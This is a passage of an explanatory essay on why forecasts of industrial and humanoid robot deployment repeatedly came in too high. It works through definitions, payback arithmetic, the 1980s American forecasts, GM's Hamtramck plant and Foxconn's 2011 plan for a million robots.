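# Why robotics forecasts missed commercial deployment dates

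## What a robot deployment forecast claims and how to check it

Robots have worked in factories since the early 1960s. For almost as long, engineers, trade bodies, banks and company heads have published forecasts of when robots would take over a job or reach a certain number. Most of those dates passed with far fewer robots in use than forecast. Many of the forecasters knew the machines well, so their errors are puzzling.

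The industry did eventually grow large. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, put the number of industrial robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Forecasters and statisticians have often used the same word for different things, so we need to define some terms before working out where the forecasts went wrong.

### Which machines count

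Most official counts start from definitions by the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft of its standard, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. The category of industrial robots is narrower. It covers manipulators, usually arms, that work automatically in an industrial setting, move along at least three programmable axes, and can switch to another job. A welding arm in a car plant is a typical example. Automated storage systems and machines that assemble circuit boards do comparable work, but *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), IFR's yearbook on industrial robots, excludes them as dedicated equipment.

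A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment. *World Robotics 2025*, the companion volume on service robots (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), divides them into consumer robots, which anyone can run, and professional robots, which need a trained operator. Wheeled robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses also count as service robots, so the name is a little misleading. When a maker mounts an arm on such a base, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. It leaves out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones.

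Humanoid robots have the least settled definition. The ISO draft requires a humanoid to have a body, head and limbs, and to look and move like a human, including travelling on its lower limbs. IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, the form it sends to robot makers, allows wheels in place of legs. A two-armed machine on wheels can therefore count as a humanoid in IFR's statistics but fall outside the draft standard.

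### From a demonstration to paid work

A robot reaches commercial use in four steps, which can be years apart. First, a team shows the robot doing a task in a laboratory, usually with objects the team chose and engineers standing by. Then a company puts a product on sale, and after that, units ship to buyers. Only the fourth step, when the units do paid work in ordinary operation, is deployment.

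Humanoid sales in 2025 illustrate the gap between robots sold and robots doing productive work. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of them did no productive work because the buyers were research institutions or companies generating data to improve AI models. Carmakers were still running pilots, usually with fewer than ten humanoids. On its survey form, IFR asks makers for installations, meaning the start of productive operation at the customer's site, but accepts shipments where makers cannot supply that, so a single total may mix the two.

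IFR's criteria require a humanoid to operate autonomously, yet IFR reported in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that current applications often need teleoperation, meaning a person controls the robot from a distance.

Shipment figures cannot establish that robots have reached full rollout, since the buyers may be laboratories. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that cited half a year's shipments as evidence that humanoids had reached that stage.

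### Who makes forecasts, and why

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi survey in the late 1940s. An organiser sends a questionnaire to a panel of experts, who answer without knowing who gave which answer. The organiser summarises the answers as a middle value and a spread, sends the summary back, and lets the panel revise, for as many rounds as seem useful. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, applied the method to future technology, and in the 1980s other organisers applied it to American factory robots. Accuracy was not the only aim, since Helmer (1967), in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, was more interested in how forecasting helps shape a society's future than in the forecasts themselves.

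Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also written at RAND, is the classic attack on the method. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi publications and found that in many cases nobody could tell the experts' answers from those of laymen. Organisers chose their "experts" unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complex issues. He attributed the panels' growing agreement to group suggestion. This is plausible because a panellist can move towards the middle value after learning only where the others stand, and nothing new about robots. The worst flaw for a forecasting tool was that organisers did not tie their questions to any outside check on accuracy. Sackman recommended that governments and companies drop the method until someone had shown experimentally that it worked.

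He acknowledged that he had not read all the applications, and he presented the unreliability of most Delphi results as suggested, not proven. He also did not compare Delphi with rivals such as trend extrapolation. His critique shows that convergence among a panel's answers is poor evidence that the median answer is right, but it doesn't show that Delphi dates are worse than other people's. Robot forecasts have a further problem because a panel of robot engineers can judge fairly well when a gripper will handle a part, but much less well when a plant manager will buy the gripper.

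A trade body's projection rests on better data, but it comes from people with something to sell. IFR bases its forecasts on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) explains that a committee of robot suppliers is responsible for the forecasts and that companies that only use robots cannot join the federation. IFR also tells suppliers that they can use its statistics in marketing and in negotiations with investors. On the other hand, suppliers see their own order books, and the federation forecasts only three years past the current one, which probably helps explain why its projections were among the closer ones.

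Banks estimate for investors how large an industry may become. Bank of America's research arm, for example, expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Such totals usually depend on an assumed price and share of jobs, and small changes in either assumption compound over several years.

A company target, such as the number of robots a company head says the firm will build or install by some year, is partly a forecast, partly an instruction to staff and partly a signal to shareholders and suppliers. The company also has some power to meet the target, so a miss may reflect a change of plans as much as a misjudgment. An individual prediction, such as a date a roboticist gives in an interview or essay, has no company working to make it come true, and its author loses little if it is wrong.

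### Why deployment comes late

Deployment delays have four recurring causes. The robot may be unable to do the task (technical capability), cost more than a person doing the same task (cost), or fail too often (reliability). It may also work well on its own but not in the plant. The obstacle is then integration, meaning the tooling, safety measures, software, layout and training that fit a machine into an existing process.

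A robot arm does nothing by itself, and the work of integrating it is easy to underrate. ISO (2021) distinguishes the robot from the "robot system", which also includes the gripper or other tool, the sensors and equipment for the task, and the program. Outside the car and electronics industries, the customer may also have no experience with robots. Helmut Schmid of Innok Robotics told IFR that he considered certification and risk analysis manageable, and thought informing customers unfamiliar with robots was much more important.

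Cost is the easiest cause to put into numbers. Buyers commonly use the payback period:

payback period = installed cost ÷ net yearly saving

In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), IFR valued industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Divided by the roughly 542,000 robots installed in 2024, that is about $31,000 each. Jurkat and colleagues report an IFR estimate that the robot accounts for only about a third of a system's cost, so a typical installation would cost something like $93,000. If that installation had upkeep of $12,000 a year and replaced one worker who costs $50,000 a year (both figures are illustrative), it would save a net $38,000 a year and pay for itself in about 2.4 years.

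Reliability enters through a second formula:

interventions per hour = attempts per hour × failure rate

A robot that attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails six times an hour. At 99.9%, it fails once every 100 minutes. These rates should count only failures that the robot cannot clear alone, so a dropped item that it picks up on a second try is not a failure. If each failure takes a person two minutes to clear, ten robots at 99% need two people's full attention, while ten robots at 99.9% need 12 minutes of one person's time each hour.

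A demonstration of 20 picks cannot reliably distinguish a robot with a 99% success rate from one with a 99.9% rate. The first will complete all 20 without a fault about 82% of the time, and the second about 98% of the time. To be 95% confident that a robot's success rate is at least 99.9%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

Here is what these differences do to the same $93,000 installation. Upkeep is $12,000 a year except in the two-shift case.

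| Case | Net yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, worker costs $50,000 | $38,000 | 2.4 years |
| Same, with the robot itself at half price (installed cost $77,500) | $38,000 | 2.0 years |
| Two shifts, upkeep $18,000 | $82,000 | 1.1 years |
| One shift, worker costs $20,000 | $8,000 | 11.6 years |
| One shift, 99% success at 600 picks an hour | $28,000 | 3.3 years |
| One shift, 99.9% success at 600 picks an hour | $37,000 | 2.5 years |
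| Plant runs half its normal hours | $13,000 | 7.2 years |

Halving the price of the robot shortens the payback period by only about five months, because most of the spending is on other things. Wages and running hours affect it far more. The 99% case is also too optimistic, since it ignores the output lost while the robot is stopped.

The last row covers a fifth cause, a shock to demand. Carmakers have long been the largest users of industrial robots, so when they stop building plants, robot orders fall regardless of what the robots can do. Few long-range forecasts account for a recession or a pandemic, although IFR's 2020 yearbook had a chapter on the effects of Covid-19.

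These causes overlap. A robot that fails too often needs someone to watch it, and that person's wage adds to the cost of using it. We can test a suspected cause by asking what would have happened without it. If plants would still have refused the robot at half the price, price was not what delayed its deployment. Sometimes two obstacles were each enough to stop a project, so neither was solely responsible.

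### Scoring a forecast

Anyone scoring a forecast needs a date, a quantity and a definition. In May 2026 IFR predicted that mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers or in private households would not happen in the "near- and medium-term future". This may well be right, but it includes no year or quantity, so nobody can show that it is wrong.

Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoids for 2026 gives a year and a number, but it is hard to check without an agreed definition of what to count. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC's count of more than 19,000 humanoids shipped from China in the first half of 2026, which implies about 24,000 worldwide. The industry report that Tao and Zhang covered puts China's shipments for the same six months at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total, which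 implies about 41,000 worldwide. By midyear, global shipments had therefore reached 27% of the bank's figure by IDC's count and 46% by the other. The phrase "by 2030" is also ambiguous, since 1.2 million might be the shipments of one year or the running total.

A miss can also be measured in both quantity and time. Suppose someone forecast 10,000 robots in use in 2010, the count that year was 4,000, and it reached 10,000 in 2015. The forecast was 60% too high for 2010 when measured against its own figure, and it was five years early. The same percentage shortfall means a longer delay when use grows slowly. When use grows fast, even a huge shortfall may amount to a delay of only a year or two.

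The robot counts used to check forecasts are also imperfect, because nobody takes a census of working robots. For every country except Japan, whose national association reports its own figure, IFR adds up the last twelve years of installations and assumes that each robot is retired after exactly twelve years. Müller reports that a pilot study in 2000 pointed to a service life nearer 15 years, and that low-cost robots probably last less than five. If a country installed 1,000 low-cost robots a year and each lasted five years, the statistics would show 12,000 at work when there were 5,000. If robots last 15 years, the statistics undercount them. The installation figures are also partly shipment figures, and a robot shipped in December may spend months in a warehouse or at an integrator, the firm that builds the complete system for the buyer.

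Checking a forecast for one industry is harder still. Jurkat and colleagues found that between 1993 and 2019, IFR data did not assign about 20% of the world's robots to any industry. The average unassigned share across countries was 45%. Since the 2014 data, IFR has also withheld any national figure based on reports from fewer than four companies, so a small country may have robots even where the data show zero.

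Definitions also change. Japan's series has a break between 2000 and 2001, when its statisticians adopted international definitions. Before 2004, the North American figures covered only members of the regional trade association. ISO's 2012 definition of a service robot excluded industrial automation, but its 2021 definition dropped that exclusion. Medical robots were once a class of professional service robot and now have their own category. A 2015 forecast of "service robots" therefore covers different machines from a 2025 count.

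All these series count each robot as one unit, regardless of how much work it does. A 2019 model may do work that once took several machines, as Jurkat and colleagues point out, so a shortfall in the number of robots may overstate the shortfall in the work they do.

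## American factory robots, 1980–1990

Unimation, a Connecticut company that Joseph Engelberger founded, put the first commercial robot to work in a General Motors factory in 1961. The machine ran for 100,000 hours and then went to the Smithsonian Institution, according to the Associated Press (*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, Los Angeles Times, 1991). Other manufacturers were slow to follow. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984) that Unimation had a virtual monopoly through the 1960s but had sold only 200 robots by 1970.

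Demand for robots rose in the late 1970s, mostly from car makers. Their sales had become hard to predict, and equipment that suited only one model went out of date too soon, but engineers could reprogram a robot for the next model. Between 70% and 80% of the robots in car plants were welders. American producers shipped 443 robots within the United States in 1979 and more than 2,000 in 1982.

By 1983 the press had announced a robot revolution. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983) collects some of the claims. The analyst Pat Choate expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers to lose their existing jobs as factories robotized and production moved abroad, along with about as many service workers. Two others, Cetron and O'Toole, expected up to 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990. *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building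 robots by that year.

Simple arithmetic was enough to dismiss most of these predictions. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 American robots in 1990, so the predicted 1.5 million technicians would have meant at least ten for each robot. Robot manufacturers were enthusiastic about their prospects, but they complained to Hunt and Hunt about "off-the-wall" predictions in the popular media.

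### The forecasts for 1990

People who knew the industry forecast how many robots American factories would be using in 1990. These narrower forecasts are much harder to dismiss. Hunt and Hunt gathered several and added their own, based on interviews with robot makers, robot users and other experts. They estimated that about 7,000 robots were in use at the end of 1982. In 1991 the Associated Press reported 37,000.

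| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 | Yearly growth needed from 7,000 | Forecast ÷ 37,000 | Stock reached that level in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, low end | 50,000 | 28% | 1.4 | 1994 |
| Robot Institute of America, low end | 75,000 | 35% | 2.0 | 1998 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 95,000 | 39% | 2.6 | 2000 |
| Robot Institute of America and Hunt and Hunt, high end | 100,000 | 39% | 2.7 | 2001 |
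| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache Securities | 122,000 | 43% | 3.3 | 2003 |
| University of Michigan Delphi survey; Joseph Engelberger | 150,000 | 47% | 4.1 | 2005 |

The growth rates come from this formula, which covers the eight years from the end of 1982 to the end of 1990:

yearly growth = (forecast ÷ 7,000)^(1/8) − 1

The dates in the last column are estimates based on two later counts by the industry's trade association. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported 53,000 robots in January 1995, and the trade magazine *Assembly* reported 158,000 for 2005. If the number of robots grew steadily between the counts, it passed 100,000 around 2001. The true dates may differ by a year or two, because orders set a record in 1999 that they did not pass until 2005.

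Every forecast was too high. Hunt and Hunt's lowest figure was 35% above the reported count and about four years early, while the highest forecasts were about fifteen years early. The robot stock grew by roughly 23% a year, against the 30–40% Hunt and Hunt expected. Compounded over eight years, 7,000 robots become 37,000 at 23% a year and 77,000 at 35%.

The Associated Press did not say when the 37,000 robots were counted. If the figure was already a year old, growth was nearer 27% a year and the 1990 stock was probably a little over 40,000. The lowest forecast would then look better, but the others would still be wrong.

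Hunt and Hunt's error is the most instructive because they had set out to correct exaggerated forecasts. They argued that physical, financial and human constraints make manufacturers adopt new production equipment gradually, but even the low end of their forecast of 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990 was too high. This error also inflated their job estimates. They expected robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two per robot. At that ratio, the actual total of 37,000 robots would have eliminated about 74,000 jobs.

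The Delphi panel, which the University of Michigan surveyed with the Society of Manufacturing Engineers, gave a figure as high as that of Engelberger, who had been selling robots for two decades. This agreement is weak evidence that either was right, because people in one industry see the same orders and hear the same plans from the same large customers. Sackman distrusted agreement within a panel for much the same reason.

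Forecasts in dollars did no better. The Office of Technology Assessment found that analysts typically expected 1990 robot sales of $1 billion to $2 billion. Manufacturers placed a record $517 million of orders with US robot companies that year. Industry analysts did correctly and widely expect a shakeout among the roughly 100 American vendors, and most of the large American producers left the business.

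### Growth slowed after 1985

By the time Hunt and Hunt published, there were signs that robot sales had stalled. They estimated that American producers sold about 2,100 robots in 1982, roughly as many as in 1981. But the US International Trade Commission surveyed the producers, and its figures, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, show shipments rising 40%, from 1,507 in 1981 to 2,107 in 1982.

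Much of that increase came from a miscellaneous category that included small teaching robots. Without it, shipments still rose 21%, from 1,163 to 1,410, so "flat" is probably too strong for 1982. But the core market was shrinking. Shipments of spot welders, the industry's most established product, fell from 644 in 1981 to 434 in 1982 and a projected 372 in 1983.

The boom then resumed, and for three years the forecasts looked right. In *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, Tani (1987) compiled yearly robot counts for eight countries using a single definition. His figures for the United States are 6,250 robots in 1982, 9,387 in 1983, 14,550 in 1984 and 20,000 in 1985. That is growth of 47% a year, the pace the 150,000 forecast required. Extending that trend from 1985 would have given about 139,000 robots in 1990, but growth dropped to about 13% a year.

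Tani, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, fitted a curve to the growth years. He took the number of robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers in six countries from 1974 to 1985, and assumed that all six were on the same growth path, with each country a fixed number of years behind Japan. For the United States his equation was:

log₁₀(robots per 1,000 workers) = 0.072 + 0.1675 × (year − 1980) − 0.7285

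The coefficient 0.1675 means growth of 47% a year, since 10^0.1675 is about 1.47. In the equation, the United States lags Japan by about 4.3 years (0.7285 / 0.1675). The equation accounted for 96% of the variation in the data, and Tani considered the results useful for predicting how robot use would grow in each country.

He did not publish a figure for 1990, but the equation implies about 10 robots per 1,000 American manufacturing workers, or some 200,000 robots if employment stayed at its 1985 level of 19.3 million. The reported total was 37,000, or about 2 per 1,000. The equation's close fit to his data was little help in forecasting, because nearly all the data came from years in which robot use was growing fast, and the equation did not allow growth to slow.

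### General Motors

Hunt and Hunt also reported that GM, the largest buyer, had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 in 1990. That would have required growth of 47% a year. GM wanted more than a third of the 14,000 for assembly.

Assembly was by far the riskiest part of GM's plan. At the end of 1982, the United States had 73 assembly robots by one count and 200 by another. The Office of Technology Assessment published both counts and cited the discrepancy as a sign of how unreliable the data were. Even by the higher count, GM planned to install at least 23 times as many assembly robots within eight years as the whole country had. Welding and painting robots follow a fixed path around a car body, but an assembly robot has to bring parts together accurately, and small errors in a part's position can stop it.

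GM turned to robots mainly to cut costs. In 1979, a small Japanese car cost about $1,500 less to make than an American one, according to a University of Texas course project based on business press of the period. GM lost $763 million in 1980. Roger Smith, who became chairman the next year, blamed labour costs and told the car workers' union that each wage demand made robots look more practical.

In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes a plan for 4,000 robots that would cut up to two years from the company's five-year production cycle. *GM's Plants*, by the Texas project, describes a Saginaw plant that was a small demonstration site for new technology, with $52 million of equipment and 42 workers over two shifts.

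GM almost certainly fell short of the 14,000 robots it planned. Car makers owned about 40% of American robots in 1982. If they still owned that share when the total was 37,000, they had about 15,000, and GM would have needed nearly all of them. Even if their share had risen to 60%, GM would have needed almost two-thirds of the industry's robots. GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, one of its most automated, had 260 robots, so 14,000 would have equipped about 54 plants like it.

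#### How much GM spent

The sums usually quoted for GM's automation programme run from $40 billion to $90 billion, and they do not measure the same thing.

The Texas project gives a figure of $42 billion for GM's spending between 1980 and 1987 on re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a case study from Dartmouth's Tuck School, puts the automation strategy at $40–45 billion. It also quotes GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, as saying in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 "on the automotive business", which covers far more than automation. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) has the highest figure, $90 billion over ten years.

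Smith said that GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989, which brings the total for the decade to about $80 billion. The highest figure, $90 billion, is therefore probably close to everything GM invested in its car business in the 1980s, including ordinary buildings and tooling for new models.

Robots can only have been a small part of any of these totals. The Associated Press put the price of a robot system at $30,000 to $100,000. Had GM bought all 14,000 robots at the top price, it would have spent $1.4 billion, or about 3% of $45 billion. At Hamtramck, 260 robots at $100,000 each would have cost $26 million of the plant's $500 million. Treating the whole sum as money GM wasted on robots is therefore a mistake, although much of the rest went on the conveyors, computers and new layouts that an automated plant needs.

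GM got little for the money by the measures available at the time. According to internal GM reports from 1985, cited in the Tuck School's case study, Japan's cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending. In the mid-1980s GM built 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. These figures overstate Toyota's lead over GM, because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts and so employed people whose counterparts in Japan worked for suppliers. Even so, Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan found that GM's plant productivity had trailed Toyota's for years and declined further from 1984 to 1991.

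#### Hamtramck

GM opened Hamtramck in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts. Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, had warned GM that it was overloading the plant with untested automation and a new workforce at once, according to Lean Blog, which cites the book *Comeback*.

IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) repeats the analyst Maryann Keller's account in *Rude Awakening*. Painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers sent wrong instructions, so cars received parts meant for other cars. The Texas project's *Results* adds that the carts often broke down. Monitoring computers produced more data than anyone could read, so workers could not correct the robots in time. A year after opening, the plant was running at half capacity.

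The stories of robots painting each other come from journalists and have been embellished in retelling, so some details may be unreliable. Hamtramck's low output is better evidence of the plant's problems. Car makers elsewhere were already using robots to weld and paint, so the robot arms alone were unlikely to be the cause. GM had connected hundreds of machines and several computer systems in a new plant with new workers, and a fault in any machine or system could stop the line.

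Many manufacturers had trouble connecting machines from different suppliers. A spokesman for the construction machinery maker Caterpillar Tractor said that the lack of standard programming languages, data formats and communication protocols was a major barrier to automating whole factories. GM tried to write such a standard, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol, but the work went much more slowly than planned.

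Hamtramck later removed technology that its manager, Larry Tibbitts, considered unproved and misapplied. He recalled that this alone improved production and efficiency. The plant's defects per vehicle fell by 73% between 1986 and 1991, the year *IndustryWeek* named it one of America's best plants. Tibbitts gave most of the credit to employee involvement, and the workforce also had six years' more experience by then, so removing machines cannot explain the whole improvement.

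#### NUMMI

GM's factory in Fremont, California, is a useful comparison for Hamtramck. GM closed it in 1982, and Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars* describes it as a nightmare. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), under Toyota's management.

Toyota's managers reorganised the work at Fremont instead of turning it into a high-tech plant. They cut the number of job categories, organised workers into teams, and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. The Texas project's *Failure Reasons* credits these changes for the plant's productivity.

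NUMMI and Hamtramck are only one pair of plants, and they differed in more than automation. NUMMI built small cars whose design and production methods Toyota had already worked out, while Hamtramck made Cadillacs. GM might have had less trouble at Hamtramck with a simpler car. Still, NUMMI is good evidence against Roger Smith's diagnosis, since an old GM factory in a high-wage state improved without a large investment in robots. Phil Benton, a former president of Ford, made a similar point about Japan, where Toyota was less automated than Nissan and more successful.

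Robert Lutz, who was an executive at several American car makers, thought the accounting was partly to blame. Managers counted the wages of the assembly workers that robots replaced as savings. They gave less weight to the capital tied up in the machines and to the technicians who kept them running, who cost more per hour than the assembly workers. This inflated the net yearly saving in the payback formula. Lutz added that a plant with such high fixed costs could earn a return only by running at full capacity, which is hard to do when car sales fall.

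### Japan had five times as many robots

Japan had far more factory robots than the United States throughout the 1980s, so the primitive technology of the time cannot alone explain the lower American number.

Raw counts exaggerate the difference between the numbers of robots in Japan and the United States. The Japanese Industrial Robot Association counted hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence, which other countries classed as ordinary automatic equipment. Tani removed both from the Japanese figures. The Office of Technology Assessment got nearly the same result as Tani by using figures that Paul Aron had adjusted to the American definition. Its totals for the end of 1982 were 31,900 robots in Japan and 6,301 in the United States.

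| Year | United States | Japan | Japan ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3,400 | 14,250 | 4.2 |
| 1982 | 6,250 | 31,857 | 5.1 |
| 1985 | 20,000 | 93,000 | 4.7 |
| Reported in 1991 | 37,000 | 176,000 | 4.8 |

The first three rows are Tani's counts, and the last comes from the Associated Press, which did not say how it defined a robot. Japan also had fewer manufacturing workers than the United States. In 1985 it had 7.5 robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1.0 in the United States.

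The 1991 figure for Japan looks too low. WardsAuto reported in January 1995 that Japan had about 370,000 robots, seven times as many as the United States, and the Japanese stock is unlikely to have doubled in less than four years. The 1991 figure was probably out of date or used a narrower definition. If so, the American shortfall was larger than the table shows.

Japanese and American robot buyers wanted different things, and this mattered more than any difference in technology. Aron observed that Japanese companies were willing to use less sophisticated robots rather than wait for a perfect design, and he saw the Japanese emphasis as "constantly on the application". Japan had no secret technology. Its first robot producer, Kawasaki, had licensed Unimation's designs in 1968, and the Americans were ahead in some respects. In 1983 a Japanese business newspaper judged that IBM's new assembly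 robots seemed better than any on sale in Japan.

At the end of 1982 Japan had 6,099 assembly robots, about a fifth of all its robots, and most were fairly simple machines. Tani found that Japanese electrical and electronics companies used many robots for assembly, while other countries used theirs mainly for welding in car plants. Small electronic parts are light and arrive in regular positions, so they suit a simple robot better than many car parts do. Technology limited what robots could do in assembly, but Japan still installed thousands of them where the work was suitable.

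*Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) compared how quickly companies in the two countries adopted robots, using a survey of 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones. After an industry first used a robot, it took an average of 12 years in the United States and 8 in Japan for half of the major potential users to have at least one. American companies had needed only about 5 years to adopt numerically controlled machine tools, the programmable forerunners of robots.

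Mansfield's averages cover ten American industries and only four Japanese ones, so they are not quite comparable. The gap is wider in the industries that appear in both lists. Car makers took 15 years in the United States and 6 in Japan, and electrical equipment makers took 17 and 2. Using a statistical model, he attributed the whole difference to Japan's later start, which let its companies learn from American experience. If so, American managers were not unusually timid about trying a first robot.

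In 1985 the Japanese companies in Mansfield's sample used four to eight times as many robots per employee as the American companies, depending on the industry. Mansfield traced much of this gap to the rate of return that companies required. Japanese firms often bought robots that would earn 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. A $100,000 installation that lasts ten years must save about $24,000 a year to earn 20% and about $32,000 a year to earn 30%. Those savings recover the investment in 4.2 years and 3.1 years respectively.

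Mansfield estimated from the Japanese firms' data that they would have used at least 50% fewer robots under the American standard. That would explain a large part of the gap but not all of it, since halving Japan's 1985 density still leaves 3.8 robots per 1,000 workers, nearly four times the American figure.

### Why American factories bought fewer

The US Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* (1991) gives the fullest official explanation of the slow growth in robot use. However, department officials were mainly worried about the decline of American robot makers, and several of their reasons have more to do with that decline.

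Early American robots were often too complicated, and their makers and buyers expected unrealistic productivity gains. One large user that had become a producer kept developing hydraulic robots, which pump fluid to move the arm, after the market had moved decisively to electric ones. These mistakes hurt American producers, whose shipments fell from $225.5 million in 1984 to $150.6 million in 1989, while imports rose from $88.4 million to $181.4 million.

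Many factories that disliked American robots bought Japanese or Swedish ones instead, and by 1989 imports had taken at least 63% of the market. But the market as a whole barely grew, with shipments and imports together rising from about $314 million in 1984 to $332 million in 1989. The American makers' errors therefore explain who sold the robots much better than they explain why factories bought so few. Disappointing early machines may have put some companies off robots altogether, though the department's figures cannot show how many.

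Other reasons in the assessment concern the buyers. Older American factories had machinery that was hard to combine with robots, which made installation more expensive. This integration problem probably mattered a great deal in ordinary plants, but it does not account for Hamtramck, which was new. The department also blamed labour unions for opposing automation. The car workers' union disputed this, and its spokesman told the Associated Press that its own skilled members often installed the robots.

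The department's most plausible reason, cheap labour, is also the hardest to reconcile with the figures. The department argued that robots had developed in countries short of labour, such as Japan, Sweden and West Germany, while American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than the machines. But Tani found that American manufacturing wages averaged $9.19 an hour in 1984, the highest of the eight countries he compared, against $6.82 in Japan and $6.51 in Sweden. Higher wages went with more robots across the other seven countries, but the United States did not fit this pattern.

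The strong dollar accounts for at least part of this. Tani calculated that the United States would have fitted the pattern at about 124 yen to the dollar, close to the 1987 rate and far below the 1984 rate. But a strong dollar should also have made imported robots cheap for American buyers, who still bought relatively few. The availability of workers may have mattered more than the hourly wage. Japanese companies had trouble finding young workers for unpleasant factory jobs, and a manager who cannot fill a job may buy a robot that would otherwise be too expensive.

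The Office of Technology Assessment reported that buyers occasionally abandoned robots after installing them, which did not happen with computer-aided design systems or other programmable equipment. Suppliers often delivered machines they had not perfected, and customers needed more help than expected with planning and training. In a 1983 Carnegie-Mellon doctoral dissertation, Steven Miller found that a single robot was usually hard to justify financially. Large companies could spread the cost of engineers and training across many robots, but small ones could not, which kept the market dependent on the car industry.

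Some senior managers asked for automation before anyone had identified a use for it. This may have raised robot sales for a few years, but companies that bought robots without a clear purpose were unlikely to order more.

Most of these obstacles existed in 1983 and remained in 1985, when the stock of robots was growing by nearly 40% a year. They help explain why American factories had fewer robots than Japanese ones, but not why growth collapsed in the second half of the decade. The fall in car makers' orders after 1986 is a better explanation for the collapse. GMFanuc, the joint venture between GM and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from car companies that blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. At $30,000 to $100,000 each, that was 900 to 3,000 robots. GMFanuc's sales fell to $103 million in 1987, then recovered to $223 million in 1990 as it found more customers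 outside the car industry.

Forecasters could have foreseen the risk of a fall in robot orders from car makers. Hunt and Hunt knew that car makers were the main users, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the forecast growth depended on a strong economy. Growth also slowed in Japan, from 43% a year between 1982 and 1985 to about 17% over the following nine years if the 1995 comparison is right, and orders from American car makers cannot explain that. A more general reason is that companies automate their easiest and most profitable tasks first, so each additional robot is harder to justify.

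The slump does not explain most of the shortfall either. American factories added about 5,450 robots in 1985. If they had kept adding that many every year, they would have had about 47,000 in 1990, still fewer than the lowest forecast. To reach 100,000, they would have had to add an average of 16,000 a year, three times as many as in the best year of the boom. In the third quarter of 1990, after the market had recovered, new orders came to 1,236 robots, a rate of about 5,000 a year.

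## Foxconn's plan for a million robots, 2011–2016

Foxconn, the trading name of Taiwan's Hon Hai Precision Industry, assembles iPhones for Apple and electronics for many other companies. In 2011 it had about 1.2 million employees, most of them in mainland China. Wages there were rising, and a series of worker suicides had drawn criticism of its working conditions. In late July its founder and chairman, Terry Gou, said robots would take over routine work such as spraying, welding and assembling. According to a newspaper report reposted by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong workers' rights group, Foxconn had 10,000 robots and planned to have 300,000 the next year and a million within three years.

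Gou's plan required the number of robots at Foxconn to grow by an average factor of 4.6 a year for three years, including a factor of 30 in the first year. General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots had required growth of 47% a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* compared Gou's target with IFR's counts of 52,290 industrial robots in China and 1,035,016 worldwide. Meeting the target would have given Foxconn nearly as many robots by 2014 as IFR had counted in the world.

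The target also fitted badly with Foxconn's other numbers. The company said it would replace 500,000 workers in three to five years, which is half a worker per robot. Gartner analyst Jamie Wang thought one robot running around the clock might replace two workers and possibly four, according to MIT Technology Review's *Migrant Workers in China Face Competition from Robots* (2012). At two workers each, a million robots would have replaced 2 million people, far more than Foxconn employed, so Gou probably did not base the target on the number of jobs to be replaced.

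Some robot executives called the announcement a ploy to keep workers in line. Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor in Quebec, concluded from his calculations in CoRo Blog's *The truth about Foxconn’s Foxbot industrial robots* that no company could double the world's robot population in three years. Others believed the announcement. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reported in *The Second Machine Age*, published in January 2014, that Foxconn had already installed hundreds of thousands of robots. Holcombe's *It will be some time before robots will replace Foxconn's workers* cited analysts who thought the company trailed its competitors in automation.

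### What Foxconn installed

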